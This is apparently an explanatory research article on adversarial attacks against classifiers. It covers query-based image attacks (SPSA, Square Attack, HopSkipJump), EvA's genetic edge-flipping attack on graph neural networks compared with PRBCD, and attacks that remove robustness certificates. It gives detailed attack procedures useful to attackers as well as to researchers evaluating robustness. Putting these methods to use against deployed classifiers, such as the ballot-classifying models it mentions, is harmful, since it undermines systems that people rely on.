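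| Distance from the jump | Smoothed slope | Share of noisy copies that cross | Chance that none of 100 copies crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399/σ | 50% | practically 0 |
| 1σ | 0.242/σ | 15.9% | practically 0 |
| 2σ | 0.054/σ | 2.3% | 10% |
| 4σ | 0.00013/σ | 0.003% | 99.7% |

The slope of the smoothed objective falls by a factor of about 1,800 between one and four σ. It is still positive at four σ, but an attacker who draws 100 copies there will nearly always get 100 identical results and estimate the slope as exactly zero.

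For a jump at distance $d$, increasing the noise makes the smoothed slope steeper until $\sigma=d$ and flatter beyond it. But in an image with 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, noise of size $\sigma$ on each pixel moves the image by about $388\sigma$ in total and only about $\sigma$ in any one direction. Noise wide enough to cross a distant boundary therefore takes the image very far from the original, where the model may behave quite differently.

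Wide noise can also change which candidate looks best. Suppose a model makes three mistakes within a narrow interval of width $0.2\sigma$, two mistakes within a distant interval of width $4\sigma$, and none elsewhere. Only 8% of the noisy copies drawn around the centre of the narrow interval stay inside it, so the smoothed count there is 0.24. The smoothed count at the centre of the wide interval is 1.91, so an attacker who maximises it chooses the wide interval and gets two mistakes instead of three.

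*Global Optimization with A Power-Transformed Objective and Gaussian Smoothing* (Xu, 2024) proposes raising the objective to a high power before smoothing it. In the example, the seventh power turns three mistakes into 2,187 and two into 128. The smoothed values are then 174 in the narrow interval and 122 in the wide one, so the better candidate scores higher. Xu proves that a large enough power brings the best point of the smoothed objective as close as desired to the true best point. The proof assumes a continuous objective with a single highest point, but accuracy isn't continuous and usually has many equally good optima. The noise also still has to reach the narrow interval for its mistakes to affect the smoothed value.

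Researchers have used similar estimates to optimise a non-differentiable score directly, but in training rather than in attacks. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023) introduced MeZO, which trains a language model by running it with slightly altered weights. *FZOO* (2025) is a faster successor. Both optimised F1 on SQuAD, a question-answering test where F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. FZOO improved F1 by an average of 5.53% over MeZO. F1 gives partial credit and is averaged over many questions, so it changes far more often than the label of a single image.

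In principle the same method can handle edge flips, because the noise doesn't have to be Gaussian. Wierstra and colleagues require only a distribution whose log-density has derivatives with respect to its parameters. If an attacker flips each edge $e$ independently with probability $P_e$, and $z_e$ is 1 when the edge flips and 0 otherwise, the slope with respect to $P_e$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(z)\,\frac{z_e-P_e}{P_e(1-P_e)}\right].$$

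An attacker could then adjust flip probabilities, as PRBCD does, but run the model only on graphs where each edge is either present or absent, and score them by accuracy. The number of possible edges makes this difficult. If the attacker spreads 75 flips evenly over the 3.9 million pairs of papers in CoraML, each flip appears in about one in 53,000 samples. The attacker would need a much smaller set of candidate edges for such an estimate to be useful.

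### Two queries for all pixels

SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), the method that Uesato and colleagues used against defended image classifiers, estimates a slope from two queries. It draws a random vector $v$ with an entry of $+1$ or $-1$ for each pixel value, runs the model on $x+\delta v$ and $x-\delta v$, and computes for each pixel value $i$

$$\hat g_i=\frac{f(x+\delta v)-f(x-\delta v)}{2\delta\,v_i}.$$

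The numerator is the same for every pixel. If $f$ is smooth and $\delta$ is small, the difference divided by $2\delta$ is roughly $\sum_j v_j\,\partial_j f$. Since $v_i$ is $\pm1$, dividing by it is the same as multiplying by it, so the estimate equals $\partial_i f$ plus a term $v_iv_j\,\partial_j f$ for each other pixel $j$. Each product $v_iv_j$ is as likely to be $+1$ as $-1$, so these terms average to zero. Uesato and colleagues average the estimates from several random vectors, take a step that lowers the loss, bring the image back within the budget and repeat. They use $\pm1$ rather than normal random numbers because the formula divides by $v_i$, and normal random numbers fall near zero often enough that their reciprocals have no finite average.

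On the single step from the table above, SPSA estimates a slope of $1/(2\delta)$ within a distance $\delta$ of the jump and zero beyond it. The logit margin avoids these zero estimates because it changes with almost any change to the image. SPSA can still behave differently from an ordinary gradient on the same loss, because a gradient describes an infinitesimal neighbourhood, while SPSA measures the change over a finite distance and can step across small irregularities. Uesato and colleagues also tried natural evolution strategies and concluded that the choice between such optimisers was relatively unimportant.

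### Proposing a change and keeping it if it helps

Random search doesn't need a gradient. It makes a random change to the current candidate and keeps the change only if the objective improves. This requires determining which of two candidates is better, but not by how much.

Square Attack applies this loop to images. The version that allows each pixel value to change by at most $\epsilon$ starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, randomly raising or lowering each colour channel of each stripe by $\epsilon$. It then places a square at a random position, adds either $2\epsilon$ or $-2\epsilon$ to every pixel in the square for each colour channel, and clips the total change to between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$. A pixel at $+\epsilon$ therefore moves to $-\epsilon$ if it receives $-2\epsilon$ and stays at $+\epsilon$ if it receives $+2\epsilon$. Except near black or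 white, every pixel value always differs from the original by the full $\epsilon$, so the search only has to choose signs.

The attack keeps the new image if the margin has fallen, and stops when the label changes or the queries run out. The squares start at 5% of the image's area, or about 50 by 50 pixels in a 224-by-224 image, and shrink on a fixed schedule.

The shape of the proposed changes greatly affects how many queries the search needs. Convolutional networks apply filters to small square windows of an image, and Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of changed pixels, a square fully covers the most windows. On a standard ImageNet classifier, replacing scattered pixels with squares cut the average number of queries from 339 to 73.

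Square Attack's loop could also rank candidates by another objective, such as the 0-1 loss. But the loop accepts a candidate only if it is strictly better than the current one, so with the 0-1 loss on a single image, it would accept nothing until the label changed. Each proposal would be a single square painted over the original stripes, and the attack could never build up a change from several squares. The paper's convergence proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a smooth loss. When the objective covers many inputs, misclassifying only some of them still improves it, so the same loop can work on accuracy directly. A genetic algorithm such as EvA extends the loop by keeping many candidates and combining them.

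### Starting from a change that is too large

An attacker who sees only labels can't compute a margin. For a single image, each query shows only whether the model's prediction is right or wrong, and near the original image it is nearly always right. Label-only attacks therefore start from an image that the model already misclassifies, however different it looks, and bring it closer to the original.

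Ilyas and colleagues combined this idea with smoothing. They start from an image of the class they want the model to predict, make many copies with random noise added, and record how highly the model ranks that class on each copy. If the model reveals only its top label, they count how often that label is the class they want. They use the average result in place of the hidden probability and estimate the gradient of this average with natural evolution strategies. The attack alternates between raising the average and moving the image closer to the original, which is the image being attacked. It succeeded on 90% of 100 ImageNet images, with each pixel value within 0.05 of the original on a scale from 0 to 1.

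Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, replace the yes-or-no outcome with a distance. For a direction $\theta$, they define

$$g(\theta)=\min\left\{\lambda>0:\ \text{the label at } x+\lambda\,\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\ \text{is not } y\right\},$$

which is how far the attacker must move the input in that direction before its label changes. The set of points where the label changes is called the decision boundary. Turning the direction slightly usually changes this distance slightly, so $g$ has slopes where the 0-1 loss has none.

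In the earlier three-class example, maximising cross-entropy moved the input straight up and left the label unchanged. In a direction tilted by an angle $a$ from straight up, the label changes at a distance of $1/(\cos a+\sin a)$. This distance is 1 for straight up, 0.86 for a tilt of 10 degrees and 0.71 for the diagonal. Any small tilt shortens the distance, so an attacker who sees only labels moves towards the diagonal, where the label changes within the budget of 0.8.

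To measure $g$, Cheng and colleagues first move along the line in equal steps until the label changes, then locate the crossing more precisely by binary search. On the diagonal, the label is right at 0.5 and wrong at 1.0. A query at 0.75 returns a wrong label, so the boundary lies between 0.5 and 0.75. A query at 0.625 returns the right label, so the boundary lies between 0.625 and 0.75. Each query halves the interval, so nine queries reduce its width from 0.5 to about 0.001. The method can overestimate the distance if an initial step jumps over a thin region where the model is wrong.

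The attack then estimates the slope of $g$ by turning the direction slightly, using a random vector $u$, and measuring the distance again:

$$\hat g=\frac{g(\theta+\beta u)-g(\theta)}{\beta}\,u .$$

The attack averages 20 such estimates and adjusts the direction to reduce the distance. The new boundary point is usually close to the old one, so each later search starts from the previous distance and widens its interval by 1% at a time. Because the attack doesn't need the model's gradients, Cheng and colleagues could also use it on gradient-boosted decision trees, which have none.

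### A direction from labels at the boundary

Measuring a full distance for every random direction takes many queries. HopSkipJump (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019, *HopSkipJumpAttack*) instead gets some information from a single label. It starts by blending random noise into the image until the model misclassifies it. A binary search along the line back to the original then finds a point $x_t$ just on the misclassified side of the boundary.

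From there, the attack takes small steps of length $\delta$ in $B$ random directions $u_b$. Let $s$ be $+1$ where the model is wrong and $-1$ where it is right. The estimated direction is

$$v=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}s(x_t+\delta u_b)\,u_b .$$

Suppose the boundary is a vertical line and the model mislabels points to its right. The directions $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ lead to wrong labels, while $(-1,0)$ and $(-0.6,0.8)$ lead to correct ones. Adding the first two, subtracting the other two and dividing by four gives $(0.8,0)$. The vertical parts cancel, so the result points directly away from the boundary. Chen and colleagues prove that, as $\delta$ shrinks, the expected estimate aligns with the negative gradient of the margin, even though the attack never uses the margin's value.

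This is close to applying the smoothing estimate to a step function at its jump, where the smoothed slope is steepest. Further from the jump, all the labels are the same and the estimate contains only noise. In practice, the binary search stops slightly inside the wrong region, so more than half of the labels are wrong. Chen and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average label from each one.

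The attack next moves along $v$, deeper into the wrong region, halving the step as needed to keep the result misclassified. The line from this new point back to the original usually crosses the boundary closer to the original than before. The next binary search finds that crossing, and the cycle repeats. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 queries per image, the median distance from the original was 0.56, compared with 2.07 for the attack by Cheng and colleagues.

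Recent label-only attacks still use the distance to the boundary. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tests three of them on models that classify ballots. RayS searches efficiently for the direction with the nearest boundary. SurFree treats the boundary as a flat surface and uses geometry to find a closer point on it. ADBA uses an approximate boundary because locating the exact one takes many queries. An attacker can often compare two directions without knowing exact distances. If the model is wrong at some distance along one direction and right at the same distance along the other, the first direction probably has the nearer boundary.

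*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) also uses only the top label and adopts RayS's objective of minimising the distance over a discrete set of directions. *GuidedRay* (2026) searches for directions that lead to a particular wrong class, which is harder than causing just any mistake.

### Is the distance itself a proxy?

The true objective depends on what the attacker wants. Chen and colleagues state the goal as finding the closest image that the model misclassifies. For that goal, the true objective is the distance, and the only error comes from stopping the binary search early. An evaluator with a fixed distance budget instead wants to know the share of images that have an adversarial example within that budget.

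With a fixed budget, the distance is a proxy for the true objective, as the margin is. An image has an adversarial example within the budget exactly when its shortest distance over all directions is no greater than the budget, so minimising the distance perfectly would determine whether one exists. Before the search reaches that minimum, however, reducing the distance does not always lower accuracy. With a budget of 0.8, reducing an image's distance from 2.0 to 0.9 leaves accuracy unchanged, while reducing it from 0.81 to 0.79 produces a mistake.

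The difference also affects comparisons between attacks. Suppose one attack reaches distances of 0.7, 2.0 and 3.0 on three images, and another reaches 0.9 on all three. The second has a much lower median distance (0.9 against 2.0), but only the first causes a mistake within the budget of 0.8. Chen and colleagues report both the median distance and the success rate at various distance limits, and an evaluator interested in accuracy should use the success rate.

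The distance is a proxy for success within a fixed budget, but a fairly safe one for a single image. Minimising it requires no scores from the model, and its exact minimum shows whether an attack can succeed within that budget, unlike the maximum of cross-entropy.

### Flat regions

Graph attacks on a single node face the same problem as label-only attacks on a single image. Suppose the model misclassifies a paper in CoraML only after two particular edge flips. Counting only links that touch this paper, there are 2,809 possible flips and nearly four million pairs. If only one pair works, every other pair gets the same accuracy, including those that contain one of the two flips. A search that ranks pairs by accuracy therefore has to try about two million on average, even if it never repeats one.

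A margin can make this far easier. The attacker could test all 2,809 single flips, keep the one that lowers the margin most, and then test the remaining 2,808 as the second flip. This finds a successful pair within 5,617 queries if the best single flip belongs to one. It may not, because two flips that each raise the margin alone can lower it together.

EvA therefore uses the tanh-margin on single nodes. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested it on CoraML, allowing one to ten flips per node. PRBCD did better with one flip, but EvA did better with two or more. With ten flips, PRBCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on only two. Both attacks optimised the tanh-margin here, so EvA's advantage can't have come from optimising accuracy, and more likely came from searching whole sets of edges.

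On the full test set of 281 papers, each additional mistake lowers accuracy by about 0.36 percentage points. At 81% accuracy, the model gets about 228 papers right. If the margins of those papers were spread evenly between 0 and 4, lowering them all together would cause a new mistake for each 0.018 they fell, so a search would rarely have to go far before accuracy changed.

Some flat regions remain, though. A set of flips that brings ten papers close to the boundary without changing a label gives the same accuracy as a set that does nothing, even though one more flip might then cause several mistakes. An attacker with access to scores could rank candidates by accuracy and use the tanh-margin only to break ties, which would keep accuracy as the goal while rewarding progress within a flat region. An attacker who sees only labels could, like the image attacks, start with more flips than the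 budget allows and remove them as long as the labels stay wrong.

The table assumes that the attacker wants to cause mistakes within a fixed budget, except in the case of FZOO, which trains a model. "At the optimum" means that knowing the exact best value would show whether an adversarial example exists for one input.

| Method | What it reads | What it optimises | Is this the true objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
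| Natural evolution strategies with scores (Ilyas and colleagues) | Class probabilities | Probability of a chosen wrong class, averaged over noise | No |
| Natural evolution strategies with labels (Ilyas and colleagues) | Labels | Rank of a chosen wrong class, averaged over noise | No, a smoothed version of it |
| SPSA (Uesato and colleagues) | Logits | Margin | At the optimum |
| Square Attack (Andriushchenko and colleagues) | Scores | Margin | At the optimum |
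| Boundary distance (Cheng and colleagues) | Labels | Distance to the boundary along a direction | At the optimum |
| HopSkipJump (Chen and colleagues) | Labels | Distance from the original to a misclassified image | At the optimum |
| *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* | Top label | Distance to the boundary over a discrete set of directions | At the optimum over those directions |
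| *FZOO*, in its F1 experiments | Model outputs | F1 | Yes, apart from smoothing |
| EvA on one node (Akhondzadeh and colleagues) | Scores | Tanh-margin | At the optimum |
| EvA on many nodes (Akhondzadeh and colleagues) | Labels | Accuracy | Yes |

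## What happened when a genetic algorithm attacked accuracy itself?

EvA, the genetic algorithm that flips edges to lower accuracy directly, did far more damage than PRBCD, the leading gradient-based attack. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested both on a GCN that classified 81.07% of CoraML's test papers correctly. With a budget of 10%, PRBCD cut accuracy to 58.51% and EvA cut it to 41.99%. But the two attacks differ in both search method and objective, and the paper's experiments suggest that most of the gap comes from the search. The objective mattered more when EvA was compared with an older genetic algorithm that ranked its candidates by cross-entropy.

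### Building and improving a list of flips

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly replaces it with a new generation. It ranks candidates by a number called their fitness. Fitter candidates are more likely to become parents (selection), each child combines parts of two parents (crossover), and a few random changes introduce material neither parent had (mutation). The algorithm only compares candidates, so fitness can be any number the attacker can compute.

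Dai, Li and colleagues had already attacked GNNs this way in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (2018). Their candidates were altered versions of the graph. For each edge in a candidate's set of changes, mutation had some probability of moving one end to a different node.

EvA keeps this framework and changes most of its parts. A candidate is a list of node pairs to flip. The list is only as long as the budget allows, so no candidate can exceed the budget. Each generation has four steps:

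1. The attack applies each list to the clean graph, runs the model on the result and computes the accuracy on the test papers. Lower accuracy means better fitness.
2. To choose a parent, it draws two candidates at random and keeps the better one. This is a tournament. A mediocre candidate can still win one if its opponent is worse, which keeps some variety in the population.
3. Crossover joins segments of two parents' lists into a new list.
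4. Mutation replaces a few entries with new pairs.

In most experiments, Akhondzadeh and colleagues used 1,024 candidates, 500 generations and a mutation rate of 0.01. If that rate applies to each entry, a child with 75 flips gets less than one new flip on average. Higher rates made the attack weaker, probably because a child with many random changes loses what its parents had found.

How mutation chose new pairs mattered. Uniform mutation draws from all 3.9 million pairs in CoraML. Targeted mutation, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues introduced, requires at least one end of each pair to be a paper under attack. For 281 test papers, this leaves about 750,000 pairs, or 19%, and the number of possible lists of 75 flips shrinks by a factor of roughly $10^{54}$. The restriction also excludes some useful flips, because in a two-layer GNN a new link between a test paper's neighbour and a third paper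 can change the test paper's predicted label even when neither end of the link is in the test set.

EvA uses an adaptive version of targeted mutation, in which one end of each pair must be a test paper that the model still classifies correctly. A misclassified paper can still be the other end, since linking it to a correctly classified paper may cause the model to misclassify that one too. Geisler and colleagues apply the same idea in their first condition for a proxy loss, which requires the loss to have zero gradient at nodes the model already misclassifies.

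### One generation on a toy graph

Take six papers, each with a number that summarises its words. Positive numbers suggest theory and negative ones suggest applications.

| Paper | Number | Linked to | True class | Under attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Q | Theory | Yes |
| B | −3 | P | Applications | Yes |
| C | 2 | P | Theory | Yes |
| D | −2 | Q | Theory | Yes |
| P | 2 | B, C | Theory | No |
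| Q | −2 | A, D | Applications | No |

The toy model adds a paper's number to those of its neighbours and predicts theory if the total is positive. A's total is $3-2=1$, so the prediction is right with a margin of 1. D's total is $-2-2=-4$, so the model gets D wrong even before the attack. B is an applications paper, so its margin is the total with the sign reversed. Clean accuracy on the four attacked papers is 75%.

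The attacker may make three flips and starts with four random lists. The last column gives the total cross-entropy, treating each margin as a difference in logits.

| Candidate | Flips | Margins of A, B, C, D | Accuracy | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean graph) | – | 1, 1, 4, −4 | 75% | 4.66 |
| 1 | Add B–C, add A–P, add D–P | 3, −1, 1, −2 | 50% | 3.80 |
| 2 | Add B–D, add C–Q, add A–C | 3, 3, 5, −7 | 75% | 7.10 |
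| 3 | Add B–D, delete C–P, delete D–Q | 1, 3, 2, −5 | 75% | 5.50 |
| 4 | Delete D–Q, add D–P, add C–D | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 100% | 0.88 |

Suppose the first tournament is between candidates 1 and 2, and the second between 3 and 4. With accuracy as fitness, 1 and 3 win. With cross-entropy as fitness, an attacker trying to maximise it would keep candidate 2 and discard candidate 1, the only list that made the model worse. Candidate 2 causes no new mistakes. Its cross-entropy is high because it pushes D, which was already wrong, from −4 to −7.

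Crossover now takes the first flip from candidate 1 and the other two from candidate 3. The child adds B–C, deletes C–P and deletes D–Q. Its margins are 1, −1, −1 and −2, so accuracy falls to 25%. C is misclassified for the first time. Adding B–C lowers C's margin from 4 to 1 and deleting C–P lowers it from 4 to 2, so neither flip alone would misclassify C.

The child's third flip is wasted on D. If mutation replaces it, only a flip that touches A can help. Two of the five such flips, adding A–B and adding A–D, cause A to be misclassified, which brings accuracy to zero. A uniform draw from all 15 pairs has a 13% chance of picking one of these two. Targeted mutation, which first draws one of the four attacked papers and then any other paper, has a 20% chance. Adaptive mutation has a 40% chance, because only A is left to draw first.

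### Why a gradient can pick the wrong edge

Akhondzadeh and colleagues make two objections to using gradients on graphs. The first is that a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in an edge's weight, but the attacker has to change the weight from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

Here is an invented example. Let $a$ be the weight of a possible link, and suppose a paper's margin is

$$m(a)=1-a+2\max(0,\,a-0.4).$$

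The last term represents a unit that, like those in many neural networks, stays at zero until its input passes a threshold, here 0.4. At $a=0$ the slope is −1, so going by the gradient, adding the link should lower the margin from 1 to 0. Adding it actually raises the margin to $m(1)=1.2$, which makes the paper safer.

The other objection is that a gradient treats each flip separately. Suppose that two possible links have weights $a$ and $b$, and that

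$$m(a,b)=1+0.2(a+b)-2\max(0,\,a+b-1).$$

| Links added | Margin predicted from the gradient at zero | Actual margin |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Both | 1.4 | −0.6 |

The gradient gives the exact effect of each link alone but the wrong effect for the two together. An attacker who relied on it would reject both links and miss the only combination that makes the model fail.

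These objections apply most directly to an attack that computes one gradient and acts on it. PRBCD recomputes the gradient hundreds of times as its flip probabilities change. If both links in the example had a probability of 0.6, the slope would be −1.8 for each, and PRBCD would raise both probabilities. At zero, though, the slope is 0.2 for both, so nothing moves PRBCD towards the higher probabilities where the gradient would help. EvA can find the pair if a random list contains both flips or if crossover combines them.

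Accuracy may even be a better guide than the margin in such a case. A list with only one of the two links raises the margin from 1.0 to 1.2, so a search that ranks by margin would treat it as slightly harmful to the attack. The prediction is correct at either margin, so ranking by accuracy doesn't penalise the list, and the flip can stay in it until the search adds the other one.

To check that such cases occur in practice, Akhondzadeh and colleagues took nodes in CoraML, sampled possible flips that touch them and compared the gradient's prediction with the real change in the loss. For every node, they found several flips that changed the loss in the opposite direction to the gradient's prediction, and several pairs whose effect reversed direction when the flips were combined. This happened with both tanh-margin and cross-entropy. The paper does not report what share of flips is affected,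 and the researchers chose pairs that share an endpoint because such flips are more likely to interact.

The attacks on single nodes fit this explanation, since PRBCD beat EvA only when the attack used a single flip, so there were no interactions between flips. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interactions, because crossover also has nothing to combine in a list with one entry.

### Results on citation graphs

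In the transductive setting, a GNN trains on the whole graph, including the test papers and their links but not their labels. It could then resist every attack by memorising the clean links, which would lead an evaluator to overestimate its robustness. Akhondzadeh and colleagues therefore ran their main experiments in the inductive setting, where the test papers are absent from the training graph. They used 10% of the papers each for training, validation and testing, and repeated each experiment on five random splits. PRBCD ran for 500 steps, plus another 100 for fine-tuning.

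The table gives the GCN results on CoraML. The number of flips is estimated from the average number of links, and the number of new mistakes is calculated from the drop in accuracy on 281 papers.

| Budget | Flips (approx.) | Accuracy after PRBCD | Accuracy after EvA | New mistakes, PRBCD | New mistakes, EvA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 76.44% | 74.80% | 13 | 18 |
| 2% | 30 | 73.17% | 68.97% | 22 | 34 |
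| 5% | 75 | 66.48% | 52.95% | 41 | 79 |
| 10% | 150 | 58.51% | 41.99% | 63 | 110 |
| 15% | 225 | 52.67% | 37.65% | 80 | 122 |
| 20% | 300 | 47.19% | 35.37% | 95 | 128 |

At small budgets, EvA caused more mistakes than it made flips. Some flips must therefore have made the model misclassify several papers at once, as the link between B and C helped to do in the toy graph. The gain from each extra flip then dropped quickly. Doubling the budget from 10% to 20% added about 18 mistakes for EvA, compared with 32 for PRBCD.

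The paper also covers three other models. GAT (graph attention network) learns how much weight to give each neighbour. APPNP and GPRGNN first process the words of each paper in the graph, then spread the results along the links. Citeseer, one of the two other citation graphs, has 3,312 papers in six subfields of computer science. With a 10% budget, accuracy fell to the following levels.

| Model | CoraML, PRBCD | CoraML, EvA | Citeseer, PRBCD | Citeseer, EvA | PubMed, PRBCD | PubMed, EvA |
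|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 58.51% | 41.99% | 74.29% | 58.33% | 55.54% | 42.93% |
| GAT | 49.61% | 15.30% | 70.00% | 51.19% | 49.87% | 33.62% |
| APPNP | 61.57% | 49.32% | 76.55% | 65.00% | 57.15% | 47.03% |
| GPRGNN | 57.94% | 42.21% | 77.14% | 61.43% | 56.21% | 51.49% |

GAT did worst. On CoraML with a 15% budget, EvA cut its accuracy to 9.40%, below the 14% expected from random guessing among seven classes. For many of the models, a budget of about 5% pushed accuracy below that of a simple network that ignores the citation links and uses only the words.

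Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that EvA beats the best previous attack by about 11 percentage points on average, but this average depends heavily on the budgets included. Across the four models and three citation graphs, the mean gap between EvA and PRBCD is 2.1 points at a budget of 1%, 4.0 at 2%, 10.2 at 5%, and 15.0 to 15.4 at 10% and above. The mean over all 72 comparisons is 10.4 points. EvA reduces mean accuracy more than PRBCD in every comparison, though a few gaps are smaller than the variation between splits. On PubMed with GPRGNN and a 15% budget, EvA leads by 1.1 points, while each attack's results vary by more than seven points across splits.

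### Where the advantage shrinks or disappears

EvA's lead was smaller on two graphs of products that Amazon customers often buy together. With a 10% budget, it led by 4.6 points on the graph of photographic goods and by 1.9 points on the graph of computer goods, where its results varied by 3.7 points between splits. Both graphs have more than 30 edges per node, compared with fewer than three in CoraML, so the same percentage budget allows many more flips and makes the lists much longer.

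Longer lists may also explain why EvA fell behind PRBCD at a budget of 1% on Ogbn-Arxiv, the large graph of arXiv papers. When EvA attacked all the test papers at once, it beat PRBCD by 0.6 points at a budget of 0.1% and by about one point at 0.5%. At 1%, PRBCD lowered accuracy to 66.27%, compared with 66.86% for EvA. EvA regained the lead when Akhondzadeh and colleagues split the test papers into groups and attacked one group after another.

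Their most realistic scenario on this graph restricts which nodes the attacker controls, as if someone had bought 1,000 accounts on a social network to influence other users. With 1,000 random control nodes, 1,500 random targets and a 1% budget, accuracy was 59.3% under EvA and 64.89% under PRBCD. With a 5% budget, the difference was less than a percentage point.

The transductive results on CoraML are also closer. With a 10% budget, EvA reduced the GCN's accuracy to 60.49% and PRBCD reduced it to 65.49%. With a 20% budget, PRBCD was slightly more effective, reducing accuracy to 56.07% compared with 57.41% for EvA, although both figures varied by more than two points between splits.

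Another exception is attacks that have to be inconspicuous. An attacker can stay within the overall budget and still give one paper several times its original number of links, which an observer might notice. LRBCD, a variant of PRBCD, prevents this by limiting how many links each node can gain. In these experiments, a node with four links could gain at most two. Akhondzadeh and colleagues added the same limit to EvA. Their version ranks flips by how often they appear in the current population, because a flip shared by many surviving candidates is probably useful. It then accepts the most frequent flips first, skipping any that would break the limit.

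The restricted EvA worked well on CoraML, where it left the GCN at 56.09% accuracy with a 10% budget, compared with 64.41% for LRBCD. On PubMed, LRBCD did better at every budget from 10% upwards, although the paper describes EvA as consistently better under the limit. With a 20% budget, LRBCD left accuracy at 54.07%, compared with 60.54% for the restricted EvA, which did hardly better than it had with 10%. So many flips on PubMed touched a node already over the limit that a simpler version, which removed such flips at random and drew replacements, ended up with mostly noise.

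### Was it the objective or the search?

Akhondzadeh and colleagues reimplemented Dai and colleagues' genetic algorithm in their own faster framework, then added EvA's two main changes separately and together. The table shows the GCN's accuracy on CoraML, with PRBCD for comparison.

| Attack | Fitness or loss | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older genetic algorithm | Cross-entropy | 80.71% | 78.86% | 76.86% | 75.08% |
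| With adaptive mutation | Cross-entropy | 78.50% | 72.52% | 68.75% | 65.33% |
| With accuracy as fitness | Accuracy | 75.08% | 54.02% | 48.32% | 44.41% |
| With both (EvA) | Accuracy | 74.80% | 52.95% | 41.99% | 37.65% |
| PRBCD | Tanh-margin | 76.44% | 66.48% | 58.51% | 52.67% |

Replacing cross-entropy with accuracy as the fitness had a much larger effect than switching to adaptive mutation. At a 10% budget, the change of fitness lowered the result by 28.5 points with the older mutation and 26.8 points with adaptive mutation. Adaptive mutation lowered the result by 8.1 points when the fitness was cross-entropy and 6.3 points when it was accuracy. At a 1% budget, it added almost nothing when the fitness was accuracy, probably because few test papers are misclassified at that stage, so mutation has little to exclude.

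However, the paper's figures for the older algorithm are inconsistent. In a separate comparison with EvA, the paper reports 68.75% accuracy under the older algorithm at a 10% budget, which is the ablation's figure for the version with adaptive mutation. The figures at the other shared budgets also match to within 0.01 points. Either the comparison used adaptive mutation and the paper doesn't mention it, or one of the two tables is mislabelled, so it is uncertain how much the mutation contributed. The effect of the fitness function is more certain. Even if 68.75% were the correct figure for the unimproved algorithm, using accuracy as the fitness function with the same mutation would lower it by 20 points.

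EvA's ablation shows that accuracy is a much better fitness than cross-entropy, but not that optimising the true objective explains the attack's success. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also ran EvA with the tanh-margin as its fitness and found accuracy only "slightly better", so most of the improvement over cross-entropy was available from a well-designed proxy.

PRBCD also uses the tanh-margin loss, yet it finished 16.5 points behind EvA at a 10% budget. If EvA loses only a little when it switches to the same loss, most of that gap must come from something other than the loss. But searching whole flips isn't enough without a better objective than cross-entropy. With cross-entropy as its fitness, even the version of EvA with adaptive mutation was about ten points weaker than PRBCD.

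EvA's search differs from PRBCD's in several ways. EvA evaluates whole flips, keeps many candidates, combines them, and considers only node pairs that touch the test set. PRBCD works through fractional edges and, in its standard form, draws from all pairs. More computing time doesn't seem to explain the gap, since PRBCD barely improved when it got more. Restricting PRBCD to the pairs that EvA considers would show how much of the gap comes from that restriction. Starting EvA from PRBCD's solution would also be useful, since any further drop in accuracy would reveal mistakes the gradient attack had missed. Akhondzadeh and colleagues mention such hybrids as future work.

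The study compared where the two attacks used their budgets, with a 10% budget and ten random seeds. Both mostly added links to papers with few existing ones, but EvA used more of its budget on papers with many links and on papers with large margins. The study takes this as a sign that EvA finds solutions a simple greedy rule would miss. That may be true, but EvA also caused 110 misclassifications instead of 63, and any attack that causes that many more will run out of easy papers and have to move on to those with larger margins.

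### Related evolutionary attacks

All the figures for EvA come from its developers. Two other evolutionary attacks from 2026 add some evidence that evolutionary search works on graphs, but neither is a test of whether accuracy is the best fitness function.

GraphTextack has a harder search problem than EvA in one respect, because it has to choose the features of the nodes it inserts as well as their links. Neither choice has a usable gradient. Ma and colleagues tested it on five datasets and two models, and it outperformed 12 other attacks. The result supports evolutionary search under black-box access, but it is much weaker evidence about optimising accuracy directly, because the fitness also rewards influence over the whole graph. A candidate can therefore score well without causing an additional mistake. Ranking the same candidates by accuracy alone would show whether the extra term helps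 or hinders the search.

*SOPA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used evolutionary optimisation for a poisoning attack on a model that learns a numerical description of each node without labels. Measuring the final damage of a candidate attack takes more computation in this setting, because the model first has to learn from the altered graph.

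## Which goals other than accuracy can be attacked directly?

In principle, an attacker can replace accuracy with any other number as EvA's fitness. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tried this with robustness certificates and with prediction sets that have a guarantee. Other researchers have attacked the order of search results, object detectors' bounding boxes, and language models' replies, though not all of them optimised the quantity they reported.

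### Removing robustness certificates

A robustness certificate is a proof that a model's prediction for an input stays the same under every change up to a given size. Randomised smoothing can produce such certificates for any classifier. It runs the classifier on many random variations of the input, and the smoothed model predicts the class that the classifier returns most often. For a graph, the method creates each variation by deleting each existing link with probability $p_-$ and adding each missing link with probability $p_+$.

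A small change to the graph can only change the vote share by a limited amount, because the old and new graphs produce many of the same variations. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used $p_+=0.001$ and $p_-=0.4$, and certified predictions against the deletion of up to three links. Any three given links are all missing from a variation of the original graph with probability $0.4^3$, or 6.4%. If an attacker deletes those links, all three are missing from 99.7% of variations. In the worst case, all the model's wrong votes come from that original 6.4% of variations.

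Suppose a paper's predicted class has 95% of the votes. The other 5% could make up 78% of the variations that lack the three links, so deleting those links might reduce the predicted class's share to about 22%. If the predicted class has 98% of the votes, the same calculation gives a share of at least 69% after the deletion, which is still a majority, so the paper gets a certificate.

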